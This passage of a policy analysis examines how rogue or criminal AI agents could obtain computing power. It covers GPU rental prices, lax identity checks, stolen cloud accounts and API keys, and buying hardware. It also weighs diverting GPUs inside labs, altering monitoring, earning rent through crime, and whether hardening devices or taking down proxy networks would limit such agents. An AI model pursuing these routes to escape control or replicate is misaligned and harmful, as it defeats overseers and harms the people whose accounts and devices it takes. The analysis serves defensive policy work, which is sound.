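The price depends heavily on the seller. *Cloud GPU Rental Prices* (Laurent, 2026) found that in September Amazon charged $55.04 an hour for a server with eight H100s, the faster successor to the A100, and Google charged $88.49. Akash gave an average of $2.73 an hour per H100 in early November, or about $22 for eight. Akash has an interest in looking cheap, but *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports almost the same price from an index of actual rentals. The typical advertised price was higher, at $3.53.

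overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* tracks two services that rent out smaller cards, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) covers newer chips.

| What the agent rents | Source and date | Price per hour | Price for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One graphics card with 96 GB | overfeed.news, November 14 | $1.38 | $991 |
| One A100 with 80 GB | Akash, November 3 | $1.49 | $1,073 |
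| One H100 | Akash, November 3 | $2.73 | $1,966 |
| One B200 | EconoTimes, November 28 | $9.52 | $6,854 |
| Eight H100s, peer-to-peer | Akash, November 3 | $21.84 | $15,725 |
| Eight H100s at Amazon | Laurent, September | $55.04 | $39,629 |

Qwen3.6-27B ran on a single A100 in Palisade's experiments, so an agent that lost a hijacked A100 could rent another for about $36 a day. The worm that Guan and colleagues built needed two to four GPUs for its reasoning. Renting that many A100s for a seven-day run would cost $500 to $1,000, which most criminals could afford.

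Agents with money can't always rent a GPU, though. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that on-demand GPUs of every type were sold out in early 2026. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose almost 40 percent in five months. Such a shortage keeps out rogue agents and honest start-ups alike, even when no one checks identities. Some GPUs were still in short supply in November, when overfeed.news found only 14 offers for the 96 GB card in the table. That is enough for an agent that needs one card, but not for one that wants a thousand.

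### Who checks the renter

Many companies that rent out compute let customers sign up without speaking to anyone. *GPU Cloud Comparison 2026* (2026) lists Baseten, CoreWeave and Fal among them. Self-service sign-up can still include an identity check, and such checks stopped the models that AISI tested for *RepliBench* in 2025. But each company decides how much proof of identity to require.

A customer who pays by bank card has at least passed a bank's checks, unless the card is stolen. Akash runs on a blockchain and takes payment in cryptocurrency, so a customer can rent a GPU there without involving a bank. Most blockchains are public, so investigators can sometimes trace the payments, but they usually start only after somebody has reported harm.

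American regulators have been trying to close this gap since January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. Providers would also have to report certain foreign customers who might be training large AI models (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024). In March 2025, AGORA's database of AI laws still listed the rule as a proposal in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. VOVE ID, a vendor, also treats the rule as not yet final in its 2026 blog article *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, and expects providers to get a year to comply. On that schedule, even a rule published in December 2026 would not bind providers until December 2027.

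The rule would probably make renting harder for a rogue agent with no identity documents. It would be less effective against a criminal who can supply a real person's identity, or against a provider outside the United States. The reporting duty would not cover most agents, because it applies to training, and an agent that downloads a trained model needs only inference.

The Commerce Department moved much faster against Chinese companies. Its rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect on November 19, 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop customers from getting around export restrictions by using data centres in third countries. It requires a licence for chips that will go into a data centre providing a large amount of computing to companies headquartered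 in China or certain other countries.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure of chip power in US export rules. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. An agent renting eight H100s would reach about 1 percent of the threshold, and those eight would count toward it only if the agent rented them for a company from one of the listed countries.

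Some chip buyers in China also have to screen their own customers. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows certain chip exports to China only if the recipient has strict procedures to prevent unauthorized remote access. This could keep some agents off those chips, but the seller in America relies on the recipient to do the checks.

A provider can switch off a rented server within minutes of learning about a problem, but it may not learn about one for a long time. A server running an AI agent looks much like one running any other AI model, and providers normally do not look at what their customers are doing. Complaints from the agent's victims would help, since a rented server's IP address leads to a company with billing records, but an agent can hide that address by sending its traffic through residential proxies.

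### Stolen cloud accounts and AI keys

With a stolen cloud account, an agent can run GPU servers at someone else's expense. Programs that use an AI service send an access key, a string of characters, with each request in place of a password. An agent that steals a key can get answers from the service's model but can't control the computers that run it.

A stolen API key might be more useful to a rogue agent than a GPU server. If a developer sells access to the model the agent runs on, the agent can use the key to keep running on that model without stealing its weights or settling for a weaker open-weight model.

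*Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) reports a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which attackers made nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. If an agent needs 300 requests per target, that is enough for more than 600 targets, though a burst like this may consist mostly of short requests. IBM's *LLMjacking* describes a start-up that usually paid $180 a month for AI and received a bill for $82,000 after two days, enough to rent an A100 for six years.

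Criminals have built a market around these thefts. Sysdig dates the practice to May 2024 and describes an underground trade in stolen AI access. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, has investigated "transfer stations", which resell access to several AI services well below the official price. Customers buy credits anonymously, and the reseller forwards their requests using a large pool of keys, many of them stolen. Unit 42 says many customers are ordinary developers looking for a discount, but a criminal could also use a reseller to run an agent on stolen access without stealing any keys.

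An AI company can cancel a stolen key immediately, but only after somebody notices the theft. Many services set no spending limit and send the bill later. A thief with a privileged account can also remove limits and turn off alerts. Unit 42 responded to cases in which criminals used exposed keys within minutes and ran up nearly a million dollars in charges before anyone stopped them. Cancelling one key may not interrupt the reseller's customers, since the software switches between keys.

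These losses test how far incentives go. Unit 42 says victims have very little chance of getting their money back, so a company that is careless with its keys can lose a lot of money within days. That is a far stronger incentive than the 50 cents a year that catastrophe liability might give a household, yet the thefts continue on a large scale, though some victims presumably did not know about the risk until the bill arrived.

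As with chip cards, moving the loss to a party that can prevent it cheaply might work better. An AI company that had to absorb fraudulent charges would have a reason to set a low default spending limit. A limit of $500 a day would have cut the start-up's $82,000 bill to about $1,000, provided the limit held. IBM notes that thieves have sometimes exceeded usage caps.

Hardening helps here when it protects developers' computers, but replacing home routers would make no difference. Criminals collect keys with malware, phishing and poisoned software packages, or find them in files left publicly accessible. Short-lived keys limit the damage, and a company can make its keys work only from its own network. Some attackers also look for AI systems that need no key. Techzine reports that decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions against exposed AI systems between December 2025 and January 2026.

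### Buying the hardware

Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) lists one H100 at $25,000 to $35,000, without the server. At Akash's rental price, a buyer would have to run the card continuously for 13 to 18 months, or longer counting electricity, before buying became cheaper than renting. Buying therefore makes little sense for an agent that wants computing power soon.

One advantage of buying a server is that no provider can switch it off. The authorities have to find it first, and a single server in a rented office uses too little electricity to stand out. But somebody has to receive the delivery and plug the server in. A criminal can do that personally, while a rogue agent would have to hire or deceive people, each of whom might report it.

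Either of them might use a front company, a business that hides who is behind it. This has become a little easier in the United States. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Treasury ended the requirement for American companies to report their owners to the government. The company would still need a bank account, and banks have to identify the owners of business customers. According to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026), a November proposal from the Treasury would confirm that banks need not repeat this for every new account, but it would also specify what they must find out about each owner. Cloud providers have no comparable general duty to identify the owners of their business customers.

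Export controls stop some buyers, but not reliably. American rules restrict the sale of Nvidia's GB300 chips to China, but EconoTimes reported in November that documents filed in China link a rack of them to a Shanghai site connected with a company called Megaspeed. The rack served as collateral for a $14 million loan. The filings do not show how it got to China, but if a rack worth millions can get there despite the controls, customs officers are unlikely to catch every individual card.

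Securing other people's devices has no effect on a machine the agent's operator owns. Buterin's proposal for AI chips that stop working without a weekly sign-off could be used to stop that machine, if its chip were new enough to have the feature.

### Access from the inside

An employee with permission to use a company's GPUs can misuse them, and so can an AI agent that already works there. The quantities could be large. An agent that diverted 0.1% of the GPUs at a laboratory with 100,000 would have 100 of them, without paying the roughly $6,600 a day it would cost to rent that many H100s from Akash.

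A rogue agent that starts inside an AI lab may also be close to its own weights, which a rented server elsewhere would not give it. In the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies supplied all the compute the agents used to reason.

Better-secured routers don't help here because the agent doesn't go through one to reach the GPUs, and its operator has already given it access. The company itself has to guard against misuse. It can restrict what each agent may do, require a person's approval for large jobs, and compare the work its GPUs are doing with the work it has ordered. A company that does this well can stop an unauthorized job in minutes, but it may never find out about the job if the agent can alter the monitoring.

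### Where the rent would come from

A rogue agent has to find its own money, unlike a criminal's agent. In Anthropic's test, Claude Mythos 5 could not get enough money for even a phone number.

In a 2024 forum post about AI agents that copy themselves, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a researcher at the French AI safety centre CeSIA, treated as central the question of whether an agent can earn more per hour than its GPU costs. If it can, it can save the difference and rent a second GPU for a copy. For example, an agent that pays $1.49 an hour for an A100 and earns $2 an hour saves 51 cents an hour, enough to pay for a copy's first day after about 70 hours. If every copy did equally well, the number of agents would double roughly every three days.

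Rogue agents would soon run out of well-paid work. Businesses that run AI agents legally offer the same services, and competition pushes their prices towards the cost of computing. A rogue agent also has to pay for hiding and for replacing the accounts it loses, so it would struggle to undercut an honest competitor unless it had an unusual skill or did work that honest companies refuse.

Mining cryptocurrency on the rented GPU would not cover the rent either. If it did, the GPU's owner would mine instead of renting it out. Crime can pay much better because the victims bear the cost. An agent could make money from fraud, extortion, hijacked devices or the sale of stolen data.

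Hijacked devices therefore also matter to the rental channel, because an agent could use them to earn money for renting compute. The operators of AnyProxy and 5Socks took in $46 million from pools of old routers, enough to rent about 3,500 A100s for a year. The largest mining botnet earned $7 per machine, and at that rate it would take about 150 machines to rent one A100 for a month. Hardening home routers could thus reduce the computing power of an agent that relies on proxy sales, even though the agent never runs on a router, but it would not affect an agent with other income.

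### Could anyone lock agents out of the market?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied to Segerie that self-copying agents are an overrated threat. He argued that they would operate at the fringes of society, with far less computing power than the leading laboratories, while people tried to shut them down. He conceded that it is hard to stop an agent from earning money through crime, but thought it relatively easy to stop it from paying for computing. An agent that spent millions of dollars would resemble a large criminal organization, which the authorities have many ways to detect.

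Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, doubted this. He said that locking agents out would require governments to stop people from buying or renting machines with eight H100s, which seemed quite difficult. Hjalmar Wijk agreed that shutting down every rogue agent would be hard, noting that he could rent or buy GPUs in many places with minimal checks. A participant in the discussion had rented three such machines the week before without any identity check. But Wijk also thought the world could keep rogue agents out of most of the GPU supply, and he said he was not predicting that they would get 5 percent of it.

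The evidence from 2026 supports Greenblatt on small purchases. More than two years after that exchange, the American rule on identifying cloud customers was apparently still unfinished. Greenblatt was also thinking of a model that might need 8 to 12 machines with eight GPUs each, whereas Qwen3.6-27B can copy itself and needs only one A100. Governments would now have to watch much smaller rentals, and there are far more of those.

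Ngo has a stronger case on large purchases. Wijk estimated that a model of about 10 terabytes could probably run on 20 eight-GPU machines over an ordinary data-centre connection. This is possible because each machine passes on only about 32 kilobytes per token, and going through 20 machines takes much less time than going through a chain of weak home devices. At Akash's price, those machines would cost around $314,000 a month. Few anonymous customers spend that much, so a provider that looked into its largest accounts would have a good chance of noticing.

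The new rule on Chinese companies also suggests that governments can restrict large users quickly. Within ten days of the rule taking effect, EconoTimes reported that Nvidia had asked partners to hold server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and that two Chinese laboratories might have to delay new models. Those laboratories are well-known companies that need thousands of GPUs, and an agent that needs two and changes its name every month would be much harder to find.

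Wijk's middle position is therefore the most plausible. Five percent of the data-centre GPUs estimated by Guan and colleagues would be at least 750,000. Renting that many at the A100 price would cost almost $10 billion a year, more than any agent could plausibly earn or hide. But Ngo's "relatively easy" describes what a determined government could do about large operations, and governments have so far shown little determination to act against anonymous renters. An agent that wants only a few GPUs can probably get them, even if it loses some accounts.

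The table compares the channels as they stood in late 2026.

| Channel | What it supplies | Cost to the agent | Who checks the user | How quickly someone can cut it off | Does securing devices help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting from a large cloud company | Up to thousands of GPUs | About $7–11 per H100 per hour | The provider, by its own rules | Minutes, once the provider notices | Only if the rent comes from hijacked devices |
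| Renting peer-to-peer | Usually a few GPUs | About $1.40–2.70 per GPU per hour | The market or the GPU's owner | Minutes, but the agent can rent elsewhere | Only if the rent comes from hijacked devices |
| Stolen cloud account | GPU servers and AI services | Little; the victim pays | The provider has checked the victim, not the thief | Minutes after discovery, which may take days | Yes, on computers that hold login details |
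| Stolen AI key | Answers from closed models | Little, or a discounted price from a reseller | The AI company has checked the victim, not the thief | Seconds after discovery, but resellers switch keys | Yes, on developers' computers |
| Buying hardware | GPUs that no provider controls | $25,000–35,000 per H100, plus a server | Sellers, banks and export authorities | Weeks or longer, because somebody has to find it | No |
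| Inside access | Possibly hundreds of GPUs, and perhaps the weights | Nothing | The employer or the agent's operator | Minutes if monitoring works | Not on outside devices; internal controls do |

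## How much agents lose when hijacked devices become scarce

When owners secure their devices, an agent that can rent, steal or buy computing power loses less than one that depends on hijacking. How much less depends mainly on how much money the agent has.

### Agents with money and agents without

Take an agent that hijacks some GPUs and rents the rest. A month has about 730 hours, so

$$\text{GPUs available} = \text{GPUs hijacked} + \frac{\text{monthly budget}}{\text{hourly price} \times 730}$$

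Suppose a criminal's agent has 50 hijacked GPUs, and the criminal spends $100,000 a month renting more at $2 an hour each. That pays for about 68 GPUs, for a total of 118. If hardening removes 80 percent of the hijacked ones, the agent still has 78, a loss of about a third. A rogue agent with 50 hijacked GPUs and no money would be left with 10.

| Agent | Hijacked + rented GPUs before | Hijacked + rented GPUs after | Loss |
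|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal's agent with $1 million a month | 50 + 685 | 10 + 685 | 5% |
| Criminal's agent with $100,000 a month | 50 + 68 | 10 + 68 | 34% |
| Rogue agent that earns $20,000 a month from hijacked devices | 50 + 14 | 10 + 3 | 80% |
| Rogue agent with no money | 50 + 0 | 10 + 0 | 80% |

The third row assumes that hardening also cuts the agent's income by 80 percent, so the agent loses rented GPUs as well as hijacked ones.

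A criminal with savings could rent replacements for the missing 40 GPUs for another $58,400 a month. If an agent can rent, hardening therefore costs it at most the rental price of each GPU it loses, however hard hijacking becomes.

If many agents switched from hijacked machines to rented GPUs, the rental price would hardly change. Even if agents had been using all 5,000 of the capable and reliable Ollama hosts, replacing them would add only about 0.03 percent to the demand for data-centre GPUs. But the rental services that do little to vet customers are a much smaller market, and prices there might rise noticeably.

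### When hijackable devices are plentiful

An agent that needs only a small share of the available devices may lose nothing. Suppose it needs 10,000 home devices to relay its traffic, and 10 million are easy to hijack. Hardening 90 percent of them would leave a million, a hundred times what the agent needs. It would run short only after a cut of more than 99.9 percent. The American clean-up of time servers, one of the most successful on record, achieved a 97 percent cut.

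GPU servers are scarcer, so a smaller reduction in supply could matter. An agent that wanted 500 of the 5,000 capable Ollama hosts would run short once owners had secured more than 90 percent of them, though an agent that wanted a single host could still find one until the last few were secured.

These figures leave out the agent's many rivals for hijacked devices. Lumen tracks more than 20 malicious proxy networks that each regularly have over 100,000 victims a day. If a million hijackable devices remained and other criminals wanted five million, the agent would have to outbid them or take devices from them. Hardening could therefore affect an agent with modest needs well before the number of hijackable devices fell to 10,000.

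Home IP addresses also become less useful as websites learn to block them. An agent that used 10,000 new addresses a day would exhaust a pool of ten million in about three years and a pool of one million in 100 days. The supply would last longer than this because internet providers reassign addresses, which makes some blocked ones usable again.

### When an agent needs computing power and cover

Some work requires both a GPU to run the model and a home address to hide behind. Opening accounts in the names of many different households is an example. The scarcer resource then sets the limit:

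$$\text{GPUs the agent can keep busy} = \min\left(\text{GPUs available},\ \frac{\text{relays available}}{k}\right)$$

Suppose each GPU needs *k* = 20 relays to do its work, and the agent has 118 GPUs but only 1,000 relays. It can keep 50 GPUs busy, and the other 68 are idle. Taking away 40 of its hijacked GPUs would not reduce its work, because the remaining 78 are still more than it can use. Halving its relays would cut its work in half.

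So securing TV boxes could slow this agent more than securing GPU servers, even though a TV box can't run a capable model. But an agent with money would soon make up the shortage by renting fewer GPUs and buying more proxy traffic. Renting one GPU at $2 an hour costs $1,460 a month, which would buy 365 gigabytes of proxy traffic at Oxylabs' advertised price, enough to load about 146,000 web pages. The shortage would last only if proxy companies refused to serve the agent or if relays became expensive everywhere.

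Agents can do a lot of useful work without relays. For example, an agent doesn't need to hide behind someone's home IP address to look for flaws in software it has already downloaded.

### One weak device or many

Economists often assume that a community's supply of a public good is the sum of its members' contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) considers goods whose supply is instead determined by the smallest contribution (the weakest-link rule) or the largest (the best-shot rule).

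Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied these ideas to computer security. He compared them to the defence of a city. The city's safety might depend on the total work that goes into its wall, on the height of the wall at its lowest point, or on the highest of several walls. In his model, each owner *i* chooses an effort *xᵢ* to maximize

$$P(F)\,v_i - c_i x_i$$

*F* is the sum, minimum or maximum of everyone's efforts, and *P(F)* is the chance that the system holds. *vᵢ* is what owner *i* gains if it does, and *cᵢ* is that owner's cost per unit of effort.

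When security depends only on the least careful owner, nobody gains by being more careful than that owner, so the owner with the smallest benefit relative to cost sets the level for everybody. If owners' costs differ, a larger group is also less reliable, because it is more likely to include somebody whose costs are very high. When security depends on the sum of all owners' efforts, the owner with the most to gain relative to cost makes all the effort and the others rely on it.

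Breaking into a network follows the weakest-link rule fairly closely. Suppose an office has 100 devices, any one of which would let an agent in, and each has a 2 percent chance of being open to attack. The chance that at least one is open is 87 percent. Halving each device's risk lowers that chance only to 63 percent. To bring the overall chance below 10 percent, the office would have to cut the risk to 0.1 percent per device.

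The size of a botnet instead depends on the sum of all owners' security efforts. If owners secure half of ten million vulnerable devices, an attacker who had hijacked all of them is left with five million. Hardening can therefore greatly limit how many machines an agent collects, even when it does little to keep the agent out of a network. The internet is a weakest-link system for a rogue agent that needs only one GPU server, since a single unsecured server is enough. But if the agent is trying to run a thousand copies of itself, each server that an owner secures reduces the number available to it.

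A best-shot defence does not depend on owners being careful. When the internet provider for Japan's apartment routers blocked outside access, it did not matter whether tenants had changed their passwords.

Varian's model also bears on whether careful owners should have to pay. Suppose the owner of a hijacked printer, however careful, had to fully compensate the owner of the GPU servers next to it. The server owner would then lose nothing from a break-in and have no reason to secure the servers. Varian shows that a weakest-link system generally needs a negligence rule, which excuses anyone who meets a set standard of care. Each owner then does best to meet the standard as long as the others do. The argument is weaker for a catastrophe, where most victims are strangers who could not have prevented the break-in.

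Varian then adds an attacker who also weighs effort against reward. If effort is less of a burden for the defender than for the attacker, relative to what each has at stake, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it that way. If the reverse is true, the defender has to do everything possible and the attacker keeps trying. AI agents make attacks easier, which puts more owners in the second situation. Liability counters this by raising the owner's stakes, but 50 cents a year would raise them only slightly. The model also has only one target, so the attack ends when the attacker gives up, whereas a real attacker can move on to another router.

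### What happened after the proxy takedowns

Google and its partners acted against three large proxy networks in 2026. These actions mostly cut operators off from devices without making the devices safer, so they are a better test of how easily criminals switch suppliers than of hardening.

*Google Disrupts 10+ IPIDEA-Related Chinese Proxy Providers* (Dubois) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the January action against IPIDEA would take more than nine million devices off the network. *Google Disrupts IPIDEA Residential Proxy Network* (Fisher, 2026) reports that Google warned at the time that the proxy industry was growing rapidly.

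Benjamin Brundage, the founder of Synthient, told Krebs on Security (2026) that NetNut became much more popular after the IPIDEA takedown and matched IPIDEA on traffic, quality, size and price per gigabyte. This suggests that IPIDEA's customers could switch without paying more, but it is only one expert's impression, and nobody seems to have published a series of proxy prices from before and after the takedowns.

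IPIDEA also stayed in business by reselling other companies' proxies. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed that operators who lose their own devices start buying capacity from competitors. IPinfo's *Inside the Residential Proxy Underground*, which draws on data from more than 110 proxy networks, describes how the market was rebuilt after the action.

*Measuring the NetNut takedown*, by Layer3 Intel, a company that monitors proxy networks, provides the best measurement. Layer3 Intel was recording about 1.2 million NetNut IP addresses an hour when the FBI seized the network's domains on July 2. The number fell by more than 99 percent within about two days. The company then checked which of the 33 million addresses it had seen on NetNut in the previous 30 days appeared on other proxy networks in the next two weeks. Because home IP addresses change all the time, it repeated the check for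 an uneventful date in June as a baseline.

| Address last seen on NetNut | Found on another network, June | Found on another network, after the takedown |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 days earlier | 86.3% | 78.8% |
| 3–6 days earlier | 62.6% | 60.4% |
| 7–13 days earlier | 49.3% | 46.5% |
| 14–30 days earlier | 37.1% | 35.2% |

The two columns are very similar. Layer3 Intel estimates from the gap between them that the takedown removed about 1.06 million addresses from the market, or 3 percent of those NetNut had offered in its last month. NetNut lost almost everything, but most of its addresses were still for rent.

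The 3 percent figure is probably too low. In June, 13.7 percent of the freshest addresses did not appear on another network. Some had presumably gone offline, but others may have been available only through NetNut, which was still selling them. Nobody was selling those addresses after the takedown, so the loss among the freshest addresses could be between about 7 and 21 percent.

Some of the addresses that reappeared may also belong to a different device in the same home. Layer3 Intel is not neutral, since its article accuses Google of choosing targets to protect Google's search results. But the comparison with June is sensible, and even a 21 percent loss would leave an agent with plenty of relays.

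Competitors were ready to take on NetNut's customers. Bright Data advertised itself as an alternative to NetNut and offered a free trial. Layer3 Intel found that 28 percent of the addresses from NetNut's last month were still reachable through Bright Data. Bright Data has told Krebs on Security that everyone whose home connection it uses has actively opted in.

It is too early to measure the effect of the XCPE takedown, which Google announced on November 2. Google Threat Intelligence Group noted that the criminals who bought access to XCPE's TV boxes each had other ways to spread their software, so they may be able to rebuild. Brundage thinks the botnet was much larger than the official count of 1.3 million devices. If so, the criminals' losses may also be larger than they appear from that count.

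The Kimwolf botnet, which spread into people's homes through proxy connections, is a better example of hardening. Partial hardening made it more difficult to keep one huge botnet together, but left enough vulnerable devices for many smaller ones. After Synthient published its research on Kimwolf in January, dozens of proxy companies fixed the flaw that had let it spread. Krebs on Security reports that this helped break the botnet into much smaller pieces, whose attacks network operators could handle more easily. But Nokia, which makes network equipment and helped investigate, says many proxy devices remain vulnerable and more than two dozen other groups now exploit the same flaw.

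### The market for flooding attacks

Researchers have a longer record of takedowns for "booters", websites that customers pay to flood a victim with traffic. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20. Many booters bounce their traffic off badly configured servers, so researchers can count attacks by running decoys that look like them.

Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters*, modelled weekly attack counts from June 2016 to April 2019, adjusted for seasons and the rising trend, and looked for drops that coincided with police action. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, used four sets of attack data to study a larger police campaign that began in December 2022.

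| Action | Fall in attacks | Duration | Fall averaged over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 7.5% |
| Police take down Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 1.2% |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and arrests three operators, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 6.2% |
| FBI seizes the domains of 48 booters, December 2022 | 20–40% | At most about 6 weeks | 2–5% |
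| Authorities seize the domains of 11 booters, May 2023 | No clear effect | – | – |

The last column spreads each temporary fall over 52 weeks. Even the most successful action prevented less than a tenth of a year's attacks. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) also found only a temporary reduction after the December 2018 action, using traffic data from an internet exchange and two internet providers.

The effect of the December 2022 action may be smaller than the table suggests. Attacks often decline around Christmas, and two of the four datasets showed a significant drop in December 2021 as well, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound.

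Booters learned to return quickly. Police seized the domains of 48 booters in December 2022, and 25 came back, half of those within 19 hours. When police seized the domains of 11 booters the following May, all 11 came back. Police hit nine booters both times, and in May those nine typically had their sites running again an hour after registering a new domain.

The booter sites that returned drew 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors than before, although the total number of attacks recovered within about six weeks. Vu and colleagues suggest that new booters took over the customers, or that attackers switched to other methods.

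Market structure also affected the recovery. The December 2018 action closed two of the three main booters, and the third ended up with about 60 percent of the market. In 2022 the two largest booters survived, but mainly small new ones filled the gap.

Taking down a booter leaves the badly configured servers in place, so a new booter can use them immediately. Fixing the servers would weaken every current and future booter. That benefit should last longer than a takedown's, even if attackers partly make up for the loss, as they did after the clean-up of time servers.

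The main advantage of a takedown is speed, since hardening works too slowly to help investigators who expect to catch a particular rogue agent within days. Six weeks of disruption could help them, even though it achieves little against a permanent criminal market.

### Delay, expense and exposure

An agent that switches to another channel can still lose a good deal, because it has to find a new supplier, pay, and often reveal something about itself. These losses are missing from the count of GPUs and from the argument that agents will simply go elsewhere.

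Making payment slightly less convenient can drive away many customers. When the booter vDOS could no longer accept PayPal, only 11 percent of its PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin, according to earlier research that Collier and colleagues cite. But vDOS probably remained profitable, and its customers were mostly amateurs, who may give up more easily than a professional criminal or an AI agent that can keep trying without rest.

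Suppliers may not cope with a rush of new customers either. Collier and colleagues found that when a booter closed, its customers could overwhelm smaller booters, which then stopped working properly.

Identity checks could be a bigger obstacle. Spur, a company that tracks proxies, acknowledged to Krebs on Security in 2025 that Bright Data and Oxylabs require video calls with their customers and strictly forbid reselling. An agent that lost access to NetNut might find the same home IP addresses at Bright Data but have to appear on a video call to use them. A free trial may postpone this check. A criminal can send an accomplice to the call, but a rogue agent would have to recruit a person or fake live video convincingly.

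Each new rental account also risks exposing the agent. Suppose the risk is 2 percent per hijacking and 5 percent per rental account. The chance of at least one exposure would be 33 percent after 20 hijackings and 64 percent after 20 rental accounts. Hardening that pushed the agent from hijacking to renting would nearly double its risk, even if it never lost a GPU. Nobody has measured the real risks, and renting from careless providers may well be safer for the agent than hijacking.

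Delay reduces computing power directly. If a hijacked server lasts *L* days before the owner notices, and the agent needs *D* days to find another, then

$$\text{share of time with a working server} = \frac{L}{L + D}$$

With *L* at 30 days and *D* at three, the agent has a server 91 percent of the time. If hardening makes suitable servers three times as hard to find, the share falls to 77 percent. If owners also start noticing break-ins after five days, it falls to 36 percent. Better monitoring can therefore reduce an agent's server time more than a large cut in the number of vulnerable servers. An agent that can rent a server the same afternoon would avoid nearly all of the delay in finding a server.

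### When hardening makes a real difference

The calculations and the criminal markets suggest that hardening limits an agent most under the following conditions:

- **The agent rents little.** An 80 percent cut in hijacked GPUs costs an agent at least half its computing power only if it rents no more than 60 percent as many GPUs as it hijacks. For an agent with 50 hijacked GPUs, that means a rental budget of at most $43,800 a month.
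- **Demand exceeds what remains.** The agent and its rivals together have to want more devices than owners have left insecure. This is much more likely for GPU servers than for home relays.
- **Every supplier loses the device.** Closing one proxy company leaves a television available to others. Removing all proxy software from the television takes it away from every seller at once.
- **The lost resource was the bottleneck.** An agent with idle GPUs doesn't suffer from losing some of them.
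- **Replacement is slow or risky.** The alternatives have to involve waiting, spending scarce money, or passing checks that might expose the agent.

A rogue agent that has just escaped probably fits these conditions best, because it can't easily replace a hijacked server with a rented one. But a single suitable server may be enough to keep it running, so hardening is more likely to slow the agent's growth than to prevent it from surviving. Hardening also becomes much less effective once the agent has a steady income that doesn't depend on hijacked devices.

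## Whether present-day cybercrime justifies hardening by itself

Hardening may slow a rogue agent only a little, but ordinary criminals use insecure devices every day. If securing a device prevents enough of that crime to repay the cost, it is a "no-regret" measure, meaning it is worth doing regardless of what happens with AI.

### What the argument needs

The cost has to be lower than the harm that hardening prevents, which is much less than all the harm criminals do. For one device,

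$$\text{yearly net benefit} = q \times h \times (1 - s) - C$$

Here *q* is how much hardening lowers the device's chance of being under a criminal's control, *h* is the harm a hijacked device does in a year, and *C* is the yearly cost of hardening. The share of the prevented harm that criminals cause anyway, by hijacking somebody else's device instead, is *s*. If *s* is 1, hardening protects the owner but does not reduce the total harm to society.

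Even if the benefits of hardening exceed its costs, that doesn't show which policy should bring it about. Safe default settings, fines, subsidies and blocking by internet providers can all get devices secured. Liability adds costs such as lawyers' fees and insurance, so it is the right choice only if it works better than the alternatives. Buterin's version of liability fits the no-regret argument particularly poorly, because the argument rests on everyday harm, for which his rule would charge owners nothing.

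### What insecure devices cost now

The largest flooding attack in Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* reached 31.4 terabits per second, about 50 times the traffic of a famous 2016 attack by the Mirai botnet. Cloudflare, which protects websites from such attacks, announced no larger one in its reports on the first nine months of 2026. In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against four botnets, including Aisuru and Kimwolf, that had together hijacked more than three million devices. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) mentions victims who lost tens of thousands of dollars.

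The effect of that operation is hard to judge. Cloudflare (2026) counted 805 attacks above one terabit per second in the second quarter and 251 in the third, and suggests the takedown as a possible reason for the drop. But Cloudflare's earlier figures imply only about 130 in the first quarter, so the number rose about sixfold immediately after the takedown before it fell.

Record sizes are also a poor measure of cost, because some of the biggest floods last less than a minute and Cloudflare's network absorbs them. Not all the traffic comes from hijacked devices. Mirai-type botnets sent 46.5 percent of the flood traffic Cloudflare blocked in the third quarter, and attackers produced some of the rest by bouncing requests off badly configured servers.

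Account takeovers caused $359.7 million in losses reported to the FBI in 2025, according to *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (Security Boulevard, 2026). Criminals can make these logins look normal by using a home internet address, but the figure does not show how many did. *Twenty Million US IP Connections Used by Proxy Services* (Muncaster, 2026) reports an estimate that proxy services collect at least 20 million American connections a year. Even if every takeover had used one of these connections, the reported losses would come to only about $18 per connection.

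The total for all cybercrime is much less relevant, though people who want stricter device security often cite it. Americans reported more than $20 billion in losses in 2025, but Alston Privacy notes that fraud made up almost 85 percent. The largest category in a brochure from IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, is investment fraud, at $8.6 billion, which a secure router does not prevent because victims send the money themselves.

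For other crimes the FBI's numbers are far too low because, as CyberScoop points out, they cover only what victims choose to report. Reported ransomware losses were just over $32 million, according to SecurityWeek. At the average cost in one insurer's 2025 claims, $508,000, that would be only about 63 attacks nationwide.

Criminals used the more than 10 million devices in BadBox 2.0 to generate fake advertising traffic on a large scale, but Google did not estimate how much money advertisers lost. If advertisers pay $10 per thousand views and each infected TV box fakes five views a day, each box wastes about $18 of their money a year, or roughly $180 million across 10 million boxes.

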